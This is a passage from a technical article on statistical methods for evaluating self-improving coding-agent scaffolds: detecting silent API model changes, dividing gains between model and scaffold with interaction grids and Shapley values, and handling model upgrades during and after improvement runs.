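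The sensible response is to repeat the probe at once. Say that the seed now succeeds in 70 of 100 new attempts. This is one planned follow-up, so the ordinary threshold applies, and a rise of 18 points is 3.1 standard errors from zero. The rough 95% interval is 7 to 29 points. (The formula slightly overstates the noise, because the tasks stay the same and only the luck of each attempt varies.)

Suppose a new scaffold tested on day 9 beat its parent, tested on day 5, by 15 points. The seed gained about as much over the same period with no edits, so the new scaffold may not be an improvement. The operator has to treat scores from before and after the change as coming from different models until new tests connect them.

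The cost of probes like this varies widely by benchmark. At the prices Zhang and colleagues give, an attempt costs about $5.80 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench and 8 cents with o3-mini on Polyglot. The 1,500 attempts in the daily schedule would cost about $8,750 on SWE-bench, or 40% of the cost of the whole run, but only $125 on Polyglot.

Small changes are harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in a single comparison, the operator needs about

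2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.05² ≈ 1,570

attempts on each side, or more than $9,000 worth for every check on SWE-bench. Few projects will pay that, and a silent change of 5 points can be as large as the gain that a run reports.

### Comparing the outputs themselves

A change in the model may show up in its wording long before it shows up in a count of solved tasks, and short answers cost very little. An operator could send the same 50 prompts, 20 times each, on day 1 and again on day 8, then measure how much the two sets of answers differ, for example in how often each opening word occurs. To test whether the difference is more than chance, the operator shuffles the day labels among the answers to each prompt and measures again, thousands of times. If the real difference exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, something has changed between the two days.

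Researchers have developed more refined tests for a related purpose, checking whether an API serves the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that gives every answer a numerical score and ranks the API's answer among, say, 99 answers from a trusted copy of the model. If both come from the same model, the API's answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so its ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. A cluster at one end indicates a different model. The experiments covered quantized models, models with extra training and complete replacements, and included three public APIs.

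Partial swaps are harder to detect, mainly because honest providers differ. As *API-TAIL* points out, they may use different temperatures, repetition penalties or default instructions, and these choices shift all of a model's answers together. A test that tolerates such shifts can easily miss a few answers from another model. Other tests adjusted to the same range of legitimate settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. *API-TAIL* instead looks for individual answers that remain unlikely for the claimed model at every temperature. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest services.

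A 6.9% false alarm rate is fine for a single audit but too high for nightly use, because the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 independent nights is 1 − 0.931¹⁴, or about 63%. An operator would need a stricter threshold or a second test after each alarm, as with the probes.

The operator of an improvement run wants to detect a new default instruction or a different temperature, since either could change the scores. An auditor wants to ignore these differences because an honest provider may choose either setting. For monitoring a run, comparing the service's outputs between days may therefore be more useful than a test designed to ignore such changes. This comparison also works for Claude and GPT-5, for which outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against, but it can show only that the service has changed since the first day, not whether it was the right model to begin with.

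A dishonest provider could defeat some of these checks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers providers that recognize benchmark questions and use the advertised model only for those. SWE-bench and Polyglot tasks are public and easy to recognize, so private tasks are safer to test with.

A detected change in a model's outputs does not show whether its scores have changed, or by how much, because the model might phrase its answers differently and still solve the same tasks. On an expensive benchmark, it makes sense to compare short outputs every night and save the full probe for the start of the run, the end, and any night when the outputs look different.

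## Dividing a gain between a new model and a new scaffold

When a project changes both its base model and its scaffold, readers can't tell from its first and last scores how much each change contributed, and either effect can be large. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gathers published scores of coding agents. Changing only the model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the later Claude Opus 4 raised the score of one version of SWE-agent, a hand-built scaffold, by 24 points, from 49.0% to 73.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet held fixed, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold.

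### Four scores instead of two

To separate the two changes, the project also has to run the old model in the evolved scaffold and the new model in the seed, on the same tasks and with the same limits. That gives four scores:

| | Seed scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
| New model | C | D |

The total gain is D − A. The scaffold effect is B − A on the old model and D − C on the new one, and the second of these is the transferred gain. The model effect is C − A in the seed scaffold and D − B in the evolved one. The *interaction* is the amount by which the scaffold's gain differs between the models:

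I = (D − C) − (B − A) = D − C − B + A.

Subtracting the two model effects, (D − B) − (C − A), gives the same number. If I is zero, the scaffold adds the same amount to both models and the total splits cleanly in two. Otherwise the split depends on which change comes first in the count:

- Scaffold first: D − A = (B − A) + (D − B)
- Model first: D − A = (C − A) + (D − C)

In each line, the first bracket is the effect of one change alone, and the second is the added effect of then making the other change. The change made second is therefore credited with the entire interaction, whether positive or negative.

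### The Polyglot scores as an upgrade

Zhang and colleagues' transfer test on Polyglot provides all four scores for a hypothetical project that started with o3-mini and switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although o3-mini is the newer model. The scores are A = 14.2%, B = 30.7%, C = 32.0% and D = 33.3%, so the project's developers could truthfully report a gain of 19.1 points from A to D.

| Order of counting | Scaffold | Model |
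|---|---|---|
| Scaffold first | 16.5 | 2.6 |
| Model first | 1.3 | 17.8 |
| Average of the two orders | 8.9 | 10.2 |

The scaffold is credited with 86% of the gain in the first row and 7% in the second. The interaction is −15.2 points, nearly as large in magnitude as the effect of either change alone.

The most informative comparison is between B and C. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0% in the unmodified seed scaffold, while o3-mini reached 30.7% after the whole improvement run. The difference is three tasks out of 225, too few to show that the model swap was better, but swapping a model takes far less work than running the search.

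The last row of the table gives the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. With two changes it is

scaffold = ½[(B − A) + (D − C)], model = ½[(C − A) + (D − B)].

Each change is credited with its effect alone plus half the interaction, which gives 16.5 − 7.6 = 8.9 points for the scaffold and 17.8 − 7.6 = 10.2 for the model. The two shares always differ by C − B, which is small here because the new scaffold alone and the new model alone reached nearly the same score. With 225 tasks per score, each share has a 95% interval of roughly six points either way.

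Which split to use depends on the decision. A team that ran the search when o3-mini was its only model gained 16.5 points from it, and the later model upgrade added 2.6. For a team that already has Claude 3.5 Sonnet and is deciding whether to adopt the evolved scaffold, the relevant figure is 1.3. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit in a summary, but it isn't the relevant figure for either team. A project that reports only the Shapley values, 8.9 and 10.2, hides that the scaffold barely helped the new model.

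### What the average can hide

*CO-GRAFT* (2026) reports a more extreme case. It studies search agents before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Each of the agent's four roles can use either the trained or the untrained version of the model, which makes 16 combinations. For one small Llama model, using the trained version only for the reasoning role added 0.1 points. That role's Shapley value was 10.3 points, of which 5.7 came from its share of interactions with one other role and 4.5 from interactions among three or four roles. A reader who saw only the Shapley value would wrongly expect better reasoning to help much by itself.

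The same method covers projects that changed more than two things. With a set N of k changes, the Shapley value of change i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (k − |T| − 1)! / k! ] × [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over every set T of the other changes, and v(T) is the score with only the changes in T made. This is simply the average contribution of change i over all possible orders. It requires 2ᵏ scores, so a project that also raised its model's reasoning effort needs eight instead of four.

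The scoring method can also be one of these changes. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, studied a data-collection benchmark whose scaffold made all the important decisions and whose scorer checked the form of the answer, not its content. Correcting the scorer alone left all seven models tied. When the models made the decisions instead, the old scorer still didn't grade their differences properly. The models separated only with both corrections, and scores in the full set of eight ranged from 0.974 to zero. The four scores in a grid must therefore come from the same scorer, and that scorer must reliably give good work higher scores than bad work.

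Three more grids show how much the interaction varies. The first is the SWE-bench transfer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The second comes from *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), which compares an agent that repairs almost-correct programs for AI chips with a rival method, using a Qwen and a Kimi model. The third uses scores from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This grid starts with the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold and ends with the model Devstral 2 in the minimal scaffold nano-agent.

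| Old to new model | Total gain | Scaffold effect, old model | Scaffold effect, new model | Interaction | Shapley split, scaffold and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Polyglot) | 19.1 | 16.5 | 1.3 | −15.2 | 9 and 10 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet (SWE-bench) | 39.5 | 30.0 | 40.5 | 10.5 | 35 and 4 |
| Qwen to Kimi (chip programs) | 33.3 | 22.2 | 18.5 | −3.7 | 20 and 13 |
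| DeepSWE-preview to Devstral 2 (SWE-bench) | 29.1 | −3.0 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 13 and 16 |

In the chip-program grid, counting the model first or second leads to about the same conclusion. All the differences are multiples of 3.7 points, which fits a set of 27 tasks, so the interaction may amount to the result on a single task. The positive interaction in the Claude grid is uncertain, with a rough interval from −2 to 23, but the order changes the estimate there. The newer Claude contributes −1.0 if the model is counted first and 9.5 if it is counted second.

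The last grid is the most troubling. Moving from R2E-Gym to nano-agent cost DeepSWE-preview 3.0 points and gained Devstral 2 28.6, so the order of counting decides whether the scaffold change was a small mistake or nearly the whole improvement. Chance in the runs can't explain this. With ten runs behind each score, the interaction of 31.6 points has a standard error of about 0.8 on these tasks. (DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym, which may be part of the reason.)

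### The same scores on another scale

A percentage can't go above 100 or below zero, so equal improvements may look unequal near the ends of the scale. In principle, this effect alone could produce an interaction. A common check is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 62% equals one from 90% to 93.6%, because both multiply the odds of success by about 1.63.

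The Polyglot scores in log-odds are:

| Base model | Seed | Evolved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | −1.80 | −0.81 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.75 | −0.69 | 0.06 |

(The gains come from unrounded values.)

The evolved scaffold multiplied o3-mini's odds of solving a task by 2.7 and Claude's by 1.06. If it had multiplied Claude's odds by 2.7 too, Claude would have scored about 56% instead of 33.3%. The interaction is about 0.9 in log odds, with a rough interval from 0.3 to 1.5, and is slightly larger relative to its uncertainty than it was in percentage points. Another scale could make the two gains equal, but only by counting Claude's three extra tasks as much as o3-mini's 37.

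*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) applies the log-odds scale to GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. The scaffold's effect differed between models by far more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001). Claude Opus gained more from two of the scaffolds than the other models generally did, contrary to the study's prediction that weaker models would benefit more from a better scaffold. This is the opposite of the Polyglot pattern.

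### Larger grids and shares of variance

Studies with many models and scaffolds usually report how much of the variation in scores comes from each. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in each of five scaffolds, three times over, on 107 medical tasks. They write each score as

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε,

where μ is the average of all scores, α is how far the model's average lies from μ, and β is the same for the scaffold. The interaction γ is what remains of the pair's average score after subtracting those three terms, and ε is the luck of a single run. The share of each term is its sum of squares divided by the total.

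In a grid of two models and two scaffolds, the interaction term γ is a quarter the size of I, the difference between the two models' gains from the new scaffold. The four Polyglot scores average 27.55%, and γ is −3.8 percentage points for o3-mini in the seed scaffold. If we ignore the noise term ε, which we can't estimate from one score per combination, the model accounts for 43% of the variation among the scores, the scaffold for 33% and the interaction for 24%.

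Other studies report very different shares. Scaffold and interaction together make up 57% of the variation on Polyglot, but only about a quarter in the grid by Wang, Zhao and Ding. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in scientific agents' success to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold.

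These figures don't contradict each other, because the share depends on which models and scaffolds a study compares. Ríos-García and colleagues used three quite different models, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two simple, standard scaffolds. In a study of two similar models and a badly flawed seed scaffold, the scaffold would account for most of the gain. Ríos-García and colleagues tested no scaffolds that came from improvement runs, so their 1.5% is not evidence that such runs are pointless.

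### What a missing score costs

The Huxley-Gödel Machine shows what happens when one of the four scores is missing. In their later run on the full SWE-bench Verified set, Wang and colleagues raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. They then tested the evolved scaffold on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite:

| Scaffold | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 44.0% | not reported | not reported |
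| Evolved | 49.0% | 57.3% | not reported |
| SWE-agent | 47.6% | not reported | 56.7% |

The GPT-5 mini column contains a matched comparison, in which the evolved scaffold scored 5.0 points higher than the seed. The gain was similar on the 207 tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. By the rough method used for the earlier tables, either gain could be due to chance (the interval for the first is −3 to 13 points), though a task-by-task comparison might rule that out.

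The headline claim of human-level agent design rests on a comparison of 57.3% with 56.7%, a difference of two tasks out of 300. The two agents differ in both model and scaffold, so the result can't show which scaffold is better. GPT-5 might be the better model and the evolved scaffold the worse one, or the other way round. The comparison is still fair as a test of two complete agents, and it shows that the evolved agent can compete with a leading hand-built one.

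Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the evolved design principles "transfer robustly across backbone scales". That would require the seed's score with GPT-5, which appears neither in the main results nor in the appendices on experimental details and baselines. Several values would fit everything they report:

| Seed with GPT-5, if it were | Transferred gain | Interaction | Shapley split of the 13.3 points, scaffold and model |
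|---|---|---|---|
| 47.3% | 10.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 and 5.8 |
| 52.3% | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 and 8.3 |
| 57.3% | 0 | −5.0 | 2.5 and 10.8 |

The middle row is not a reliable substitute for the seed scaffold's missing GPT-5 score, because it assumes that the model adds as much in the seed scaffold as in the evolved one. On Polyglot, the same assumption would have predicted 14.2 + 2.6 = 16.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the seed scaffold, but the true score was 32.0%. The only reliable way to get the missing score is to run the seed scaffold with GPT-5 on the same 300 tasks, with as many runs as were used to score the evolved scaffold. A later result with GPT-5.1 Codex mini on a newer benchmark, 27.0% against the previous best of 24.7%, also lacks a seed score.

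Public leaderboards rarely fill such gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks. For a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the leaderboard includes 24 models and two scaffolds but only 26 of the 48 possible pairs. Only two models can have run in both scaffolds, so the data contain one complete grid of four scores (two models in two scaffolds). The programming benchmark USACO has no complete grid, because with 13 models, two scaffolds and 14 pairs, only one model can have run in both.

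Testing on more tasks doesn't solve this. Hardy and colleagues rate the reliability of a ranking from 0 to 1. On the leaderboard, reliability is 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete agents, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the figures for models by at most about 0.10, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from how few scaffolds each model ran in.

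### Thirty-five scaffolds and one model

Users of coding agents often blame the model when an agent gets worse, but the scaffold may have changed too. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the scaffold's effect using Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding scaffold, which updates about ten times a week. They ran 35 successive releases with the same Qwen model, which they hosted on their own server so that no provider could change it unnoticed. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice.

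These releases came from human-led development rather than an improvement run, but both rest on the assumption that a scaffold gets better if people or agents keep working on it, which the study tests. The share of solved tasks averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend (rank correlation with release order 0.21, p = 0.23). Some of the earliest releases had the highest score, 39%, and the lowest, 23%, came from the middle of the series.

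However, average token use per task rose by roughly 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of each task had grown by 8%, and newer releases called the model 18% more often. Since each call sends the whole conversation again, the two increases compound. One release raised token use by 52% in a day without changing the score, and it passed all of the project's automatic checks.

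The absence of a significant trend is only informative if the study could have detected one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably tell apart from noise. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that the two runs of a release agreed on 87.7% of tasks. The 12.3% disagreement implies an average variance of 0.0615 per attempt, half the disagreement rate. With 100 attempts per release, the smallest difference between two releases with an 80% chance of detection is about

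2.8 × √(2 × 0.0615/100) ≈ 0.098,

or ten percentage points, and that is for these 50 tasks alone. Conclusions about other tasks would need a larger difference. Luck would also spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over about ten points, so much of the range from 23% to 39% needs no further explanation.

A steady trend is easier to detect because all 35 releases contribute to the estimate. If the scores scatter by 2.5 to 4 points around the trend, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a total rise of about 4 to 6 points. It would almost certainly have detected a steady rise as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's 16.5 points on Polyglot, but it could easily have missed one of 3 points, so the result is only weak evidence against a small improvement.

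More tasks and more runs would reduce the noise. On all 500 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the scores of repeated runs often had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and that the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With that much noise, detecting a 2-point gain on the same tasks takes about nine full runs of each agent, or 18 in all. Detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 18 runs of each of the four agents, or 72 in all, because an interaction combines four noisy scores instead of two.

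## Replacing the model in the middle of an improvement run

The four-score grid works when the model changes after the search has finished. Upgrading the model during the search also changes the search itself, because the run picks its next parents by comparing new scores with old ones.

### Three effects of one upgrade

A better solver model solves more tasks, so scaffolds tested after the upgrade tend to score higher even if their latest edits are useless. A better editor model may write better edits, which are real improvements to the scaffold even if the old editor might never have found them. A new solver also makes the scores in the archive out of date. They are still correct for the old solver, but the run still uses them to choose parent scaffolds for the new one.

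Which of these effects occur depends on the new model's role. Changing only the editor leaves the archive usable, because the editor takes no part in the tests. The change may matter less than expected, since *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that editors of very different strength produced gains at most 3.1 points apart. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both solver and editor, so replacing it halfway would have had all three effects.

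Upgrading the model can also lower scores. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a set of agents for research groups, cites results from the benchmark AstaBench in which a frontier model modestly helped a generic agent but lowered the scores of several specialized agents. Sometimes the cause is a simple software fault. When MuninAI's developers first ran the model gpt-oss-20b in their system, its accuracy was 0.467 because of two faults in how the software parsed the model's output. The final accuracy was 0.563. In the middle of an improvement run, a ten-point drop would look like the result of a series of bad edits, so it makes sense to check that the scaffold can read the new model's tool calls before scoring anything.

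### How old scores mislead the search

Suppose an archive holds two scaffolds, A and B. The run edits A, which has the higher score, and the operator upgrades the solver before testing the edited scaffold.

| Scaffold | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 (not measured) |
| B | 45 | 62 (not measured) |
| Child of A | not measured | 58 |

The log shows a gain of 8 points, from 50 for A to 58 for its child. But A would have scored 55 on the new model, so the edit added 3 points and the model swap added the other 5. The child also scores 4 points below B on the new model, even though B looks like the weakest scaffold in the archive.

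The harm this does depends on the rule for choosing parents. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's weighted lottery, the recorded scores give the child a 52% chance of becoming the next parent and B a 29% chance. If all three scaffolds had scores from the new model, B would have a 43% chance and the child 39%. B still has a reasonable chance under the lottery, but a run that always edits its top scorer would pick the child and might never return to B.

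Under other ranking rules, the error also affects the scores of related scaffolds. The Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks a scaffold by the pooled results of the scaffold and all its descendants. If A and its child had each attempted 100 tasks, their pooled score would be 54%, which describes neither model. DarwinX ranks scaffolds by the total gains along their line of descent, so every later descendant of the child would inherit the 5 points that came from the model. DarwinX also has a limit on losses, so the run may reject a good edit because the new model fails some tasks that the old one solved.

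(The example treats scores as exact. With 60 tasks per scaffold, the 4-point difference between B and the child would have a standard error of about 9 points, so a real run would need more tasks to tell them apart.)

### Four ways to handle an upgrade

The simplest remedy is to keep the old model until the run ends, so every score in the archive stays comparable. Researchers can then use the new model in a transfer test. This works only if the provider keeps the old model available that long.

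Alternatively, the operator can stop, score the archive again on the new model and continue from there. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) solves a closely related problem. Its system replaces its evaluator, a language-model agent that grades the other agents' work, several times during a run. Each test record lists the evaluators that influenced it. When the system replaces an evaluator, it erases the records that evaluator influenced and keeps the rest. It doesn't rescale the old scores, because that would mix evidence from two standards.

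The system then rescores an old agent only when the search comes back to it. Replacements also become rarer as the run goes on, which limits the total cost. If each replacement comes after ρ times as many evaluations as the one before, a run of B evaluations needs at most

ρB/(ρ − 1)

repeat evaluations. With B = 1,000 and ρ = 2 that is 2,000, while rescoring everything after every evaluation would take about 500,000.

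The same bookkeeping works for a new solver, but rescoring takes much more work because the solver has to redo every task, whereas a new evaluator only has to regrade stored answers. Erasing the old scores is also important, because if B kept its 45 until the search next chose it, the search might never choose it.

*Dynamic Quality-Diversity Search* (2024), which studies archives whose environment may change at any time, tests rules that need less computation, such as retesting the oldest entries or those that a newcomer is about to replace. Retesting only A would correct the gain from 8 points to 3, but B would keep its misleading score.

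A third option is to split the run, keeping one arm on the old model and moving the other to the new one, then test both final scaffolds on both models. Only this design shows how the upgrade affected the search, such as whether the new model found better edits. But if the two arms vary as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's repeated Polyglot runs did, they could differ by about 6 points (1.96 × √2 × 2.3) by chance alone.

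Finally, the operator can restart from the seed on the new model. *HARBOR* (2026), which describes an automatic optimizer for scaffold settings, argues that any change of tasks, agent or model requires a new run, because what the optimizer has learned applies only to the combination it was run on.

The table uses the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 SWE-bench run as an example, assuming a model upgrade halfway through, spending spread evenly over the run, and constant prices.

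| Remedy | Extra cost | What it can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | None | The scaffold's gain on the old model | The gain on the new model |
| Rescore the archive | Up to about $11,000 | Which existing scaffold suits the new model best | How the search would have gone without the upgrade |
| Run a second arm | About $11,000 | The upgrade's effect on the search | Whether the difference is luck, with one run per arm |
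| Restart from the seed | About $11,000 | The scaffold's gain on the new model | What the old archive was still worth |

Rescoring costs so much because most of the money in the first half presumably went to tests, and the operator would have to repeat nearly all of them. Testing only the ten best scaffolds on 60 tasks each would cost about $3,500 but could leave out a scaffold like B. On Polyglot, at about $5 per scaffold, rescoring the whole half-finished archive would cost roughly $200, so the operator has little excuse for skipping it.

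For most projects, keeping the old model is the best choice if it will stay available until the run ends. If it won't, rescoring makes more sense than restarting, unless the aim is to measure the gain on the new model cleanly.

### Reporting a run in segments

An upgrade divides a run into segments, within which every model and setting stays the same. Suppose the seed in the example scores 30 on the old model and 40 on the new one. The operator rescores the archive and finds B, and the run then produces a child of B that scores 66.

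| Step | Score | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Seed to A, old model | 30 to 50 | Edits |
| A moves to the new model | 50 to 55 | Model |
| B replaces A as the best scaffold, new model | 55 to 62 | Rescoring |
| B to its child, new model | 62 to 66 | Edits |

The score rose by 36 points in all, including 5 from the model swap. On the new model, the final scaffold beats the seed by 66 − 40 = 26 points. Subtracting the model's 5 points from the total gives 31 instead, because the first step was measured on the old model, where A's advantage over the seed was 20 points rather than 15. Gains from segments run on different models therefore can't be added up into one scaffold gain, and the report should also include the seed's score on the new model.

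It should also give the models, settings and dates of each segment, and the score of at least one scaffold on both sides of each boundary. A graph of progress should have a break at each boundary. Iacob and colleagues mark each change of evaluator on their graphs and warn that scores may shift there even if the leading agent stays the same. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) has a dashed line after the fifth iteration, where the objective changed but the code did not.

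### Systems that train the model during the run

Records detailed enough to reanalyze are hard to find for commercial model upgrades made partway through a run. Iacob and colleagues switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but between experiments, and they gave the new model to both their own system and the baseline. Systems that deliberately retrain their base model between rounds of scaffold changes provide better evidence, because each round of training is in effect a small model swap and the old weights are still available.

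*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates two phases with small Qwen models. In one phase, the model trains on its own successful attempts in the current scaffold. In the other, the new weights stay frozen while the system searches for a better scaffold. Each search begins with a fresh archive that holds only the current scaffold, scored on the new weights. This removes stale scores, but it also discards the alternative scaffolds, including any like B.

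Short phases worked better than long ones. Alternation on the main schedule reached 48.3% on a set of search questions and 24.8% on competition mathematics, while one long training phase followed by one long search reached 43.0% and 15.6%. Kim and colleagues explain that a long phase adapts one component too closely to a version of the other that is about to change. They report each run's best test score at any point, which favors runs with many checkpoints, so the true margins may be smaller.

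The mathematics experiment also shows that it can be hard to credit a gain to one component. Before any training, the model hit its length limit on 96% of attempts, and a scaffold search with 46,080 attempts raised the share of answers in a readable format by only 0.6 percentage points. After one short training phase, a search with a tenth as many attempts raised it by 3.5 points. The scaffold edits produced the later gain, but only because training had first changed the model.

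### Trained checkpoints in other scaffolds

*CoTrace* (2026) describes a similar loop for command-line agents, with stricter rules for accepting a change. Each new scaffold or checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) runs on the same 102 tasks with the other component fixed. It replaces its predecessor if it newly solves more tasks than it newly fails, and sometimes if the two counts are equal.

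With Qwen3.5-9B, a run that trained on recorded successes went from solving 78 of 102 tasks to solving 88, with 4 of the additional tasks credited to the scaffold and 6 to training. A run that used reinforcement learning went from 78 to 90, with 5 credited to the scaffold and 7 to training. These gains are probably a little high, because the same tasks were used to decide which changes to keep, and repeated tests of the same agent vary by about two tasks.

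Training data can go out of date, much as scores can. When the developers pooled successful recordings from every candidate scaffold, including rejected ones, they had 149 to 308 per round, but none of the three resulting checkpoints was good enough to keep. When they used only 30 to 50 recordings, all matched to the adopted scaffold, two of five checkpoints were good enough. However, the recipes also differed in other ways, and two earlier runs produced useful checkpoints from unmatched recordings.

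Training helped much less on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the baseline scaffold, the untrained model solved an average of 18.7 of 89 tasks over three trials. The checkpoint trained on recorded successes solved 18.3, and the one trained with reinforcement learning solved about one more than the untrained model. *CoTrace* contrasts these results with the gains of 10 and 12 tasks, but part of those gains came from the scaffold. Training alone had added 6 and 7 tasks out of 102, or proportionally about 5 and 6 out of 89.

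Most of that gain still disappeared, but the scaffold may not be the main reason, because the tasks also changed. In the original run, the first checkpoint had gained 4 tasks in the starting scaffold, before the run adopted a different one.

Tests on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite are more informative about scaffolds. Each checkpoint ran once in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold from another group, and once in the scaffold from its own run:

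| Checkpoint | mini-swe-agent | Own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| Trained on recorded successes | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

In mini-swe-agent, training on recorded successes lowered the model's score by 10 points, mainly because the model often submitted nothing. It produced no fix for 155 tasks, compared with 108 for the untrained model and 64 for the same trained model in its own scaffold. When they did submit a fix in mini-swe-agent, all three checkpoints were right 51% to 54% of the time. The reinforcement-learning checkpoint scored highest in both columns, but its lead over the untrained model could be due to chance in either column (p = 0.52 and p = 0.16).

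The right-hand column can't show how much training helped, because each checkpoint there has a different scaffold. For that, every checkpoint has to run in every scaffold. On the original 102 tasks, *CoTrace* contains most of such a grid for the run with recorded successes:

| Checkpoint | Starting scaffold | Adopted scaffold | Unrelated scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78 | 82 | not reported |
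| After the first accepted training | 82 | 86 | not reported |
| After the second accepted training | not reported | 88 | not reported |

The four cells at the top left form a complete four-score grid. Each change adds 4 tasks to the score whether or not the other is made, so the measured interaction is zero. But scores vary by about two tasks, so an interaction of several tasks could go undetected. The two scaffolds are also closely related, so the checkpoint's equal gain in both is weak evidence of how it would perform in a very different one.

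The last column would show whether training made the model better at command-line work in general or only at working in this family of scaffolds. Each test on the 102 tasks takes 1.5 to 2 hours on eight GPUs, so filling all four gaps would take 48 to 64 GPU-hours, about a quarter of the 235 the run used.

### The cost of choosing again

When the base model changes, a project with a large archive needs to know how much of it is still useful. Zhang, Dai and colleagues say they have not measured how much of a DarwinX scaffold survives a model swap, or how many rounds of selection a run needs afterwards if it starts with the old archive instead of from scratch. They consider the experiment cheap and think it would settle whether the expense of evolving a scaffold recurs with every model release or can be spread over several. They expect some edits to become useless once a model does by itself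 what the edit made it do, and they recommend rescoring the existing scaffolds before evolving new ones.

*WHALE* gives a rough idea of the number of rounds. In a version that ended each search when progress stopped, the median search after a training phase lasted seven iterations. This is only weak evidence about commercial upgrades, because the stopping rule required at least six iterations and a short training phase changes a model far less than a new release does.

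Researchers should also be wary of the first scaffold that looks good after a swap. Of the 17 scaffolds in the *CoTrace* experiments that won their search and then went through the separate 102-task test, only 9 improved on the scaffold they were meant to replace.

A fair version of the experiment that Zhang, Dai and colleagues propose would run two searches on the new model, one starting from the rescored archive and the other from the seed, and compare the total compute each needs to reach the same score on fresh tasks, including the compute used for rescoring. If testing an old scaffold takes as much compute as testing a new one, rescoring a full archive of 40 has to save the search from testing about 40 new scaffolds to break even, while rescoring only the ten most promising has to save it from testing about ten.

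## How to run a transfer test

A transfer test runs one finished scaffold on a model that was not used in the search. It fills in the four-score grid, and only the scaffold changes between the runs on each model. Rescoring an archive, by contrast, finds which old scaffold works best with a new model.

### Freezing the scaffold

The tester first makes a read-only copy of one evolved scaffold, including everything the search could edit, which may be more than code. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let its search edit seven kinds of files, among them tool descriptions, sub-agent settings and a long-term memory of lessons from earlier tasks. If a scaffold can still write to its memory during the test, it keeps learning on the target, and its score no longer measures only what the search produced.

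The tester should also decide which scaffold to copy before seeing any target's scores. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) reran 80 training tasks at several points in one search. The seed scaffold solved 34. The count fell to 6 after the fourth stage, because an edit had broken the way the scaffold built its messages, then rose to 43 after the fifth. A transfer test of the fourth-stage scaffold would have made the whole search look like a failure. Zheng and colleagues chose the scaffold for their final tests by its score on 35 separate tasks.

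If a scaffold calls several models, a judge or summarizer that ran on the source model should normally switch to the target model along with the solver. A helper that ran on a third model should keep using that model.

### Choosing the targets

Different targets are useful for different things:

| Target model | What it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Next release in the same family | Whether the gain survives a routine upgrade | Shared habits make the scaffold look more general than it is |
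| Similar strength, another company | Whether the edits depend on the source model's habits | Tool-call formats may differ |
| Weaker model | Whether the edits need skills such as following long instructions | Almost any sensible edit may help |
| Stronger model | Whether the edits add anything the model doesn't already do by itself | Few failed tasks are left |
| Model released after the search | Whether the scaffold helps a model that nobody could have tuned it for | The model may have trained on the benchmark's answers |

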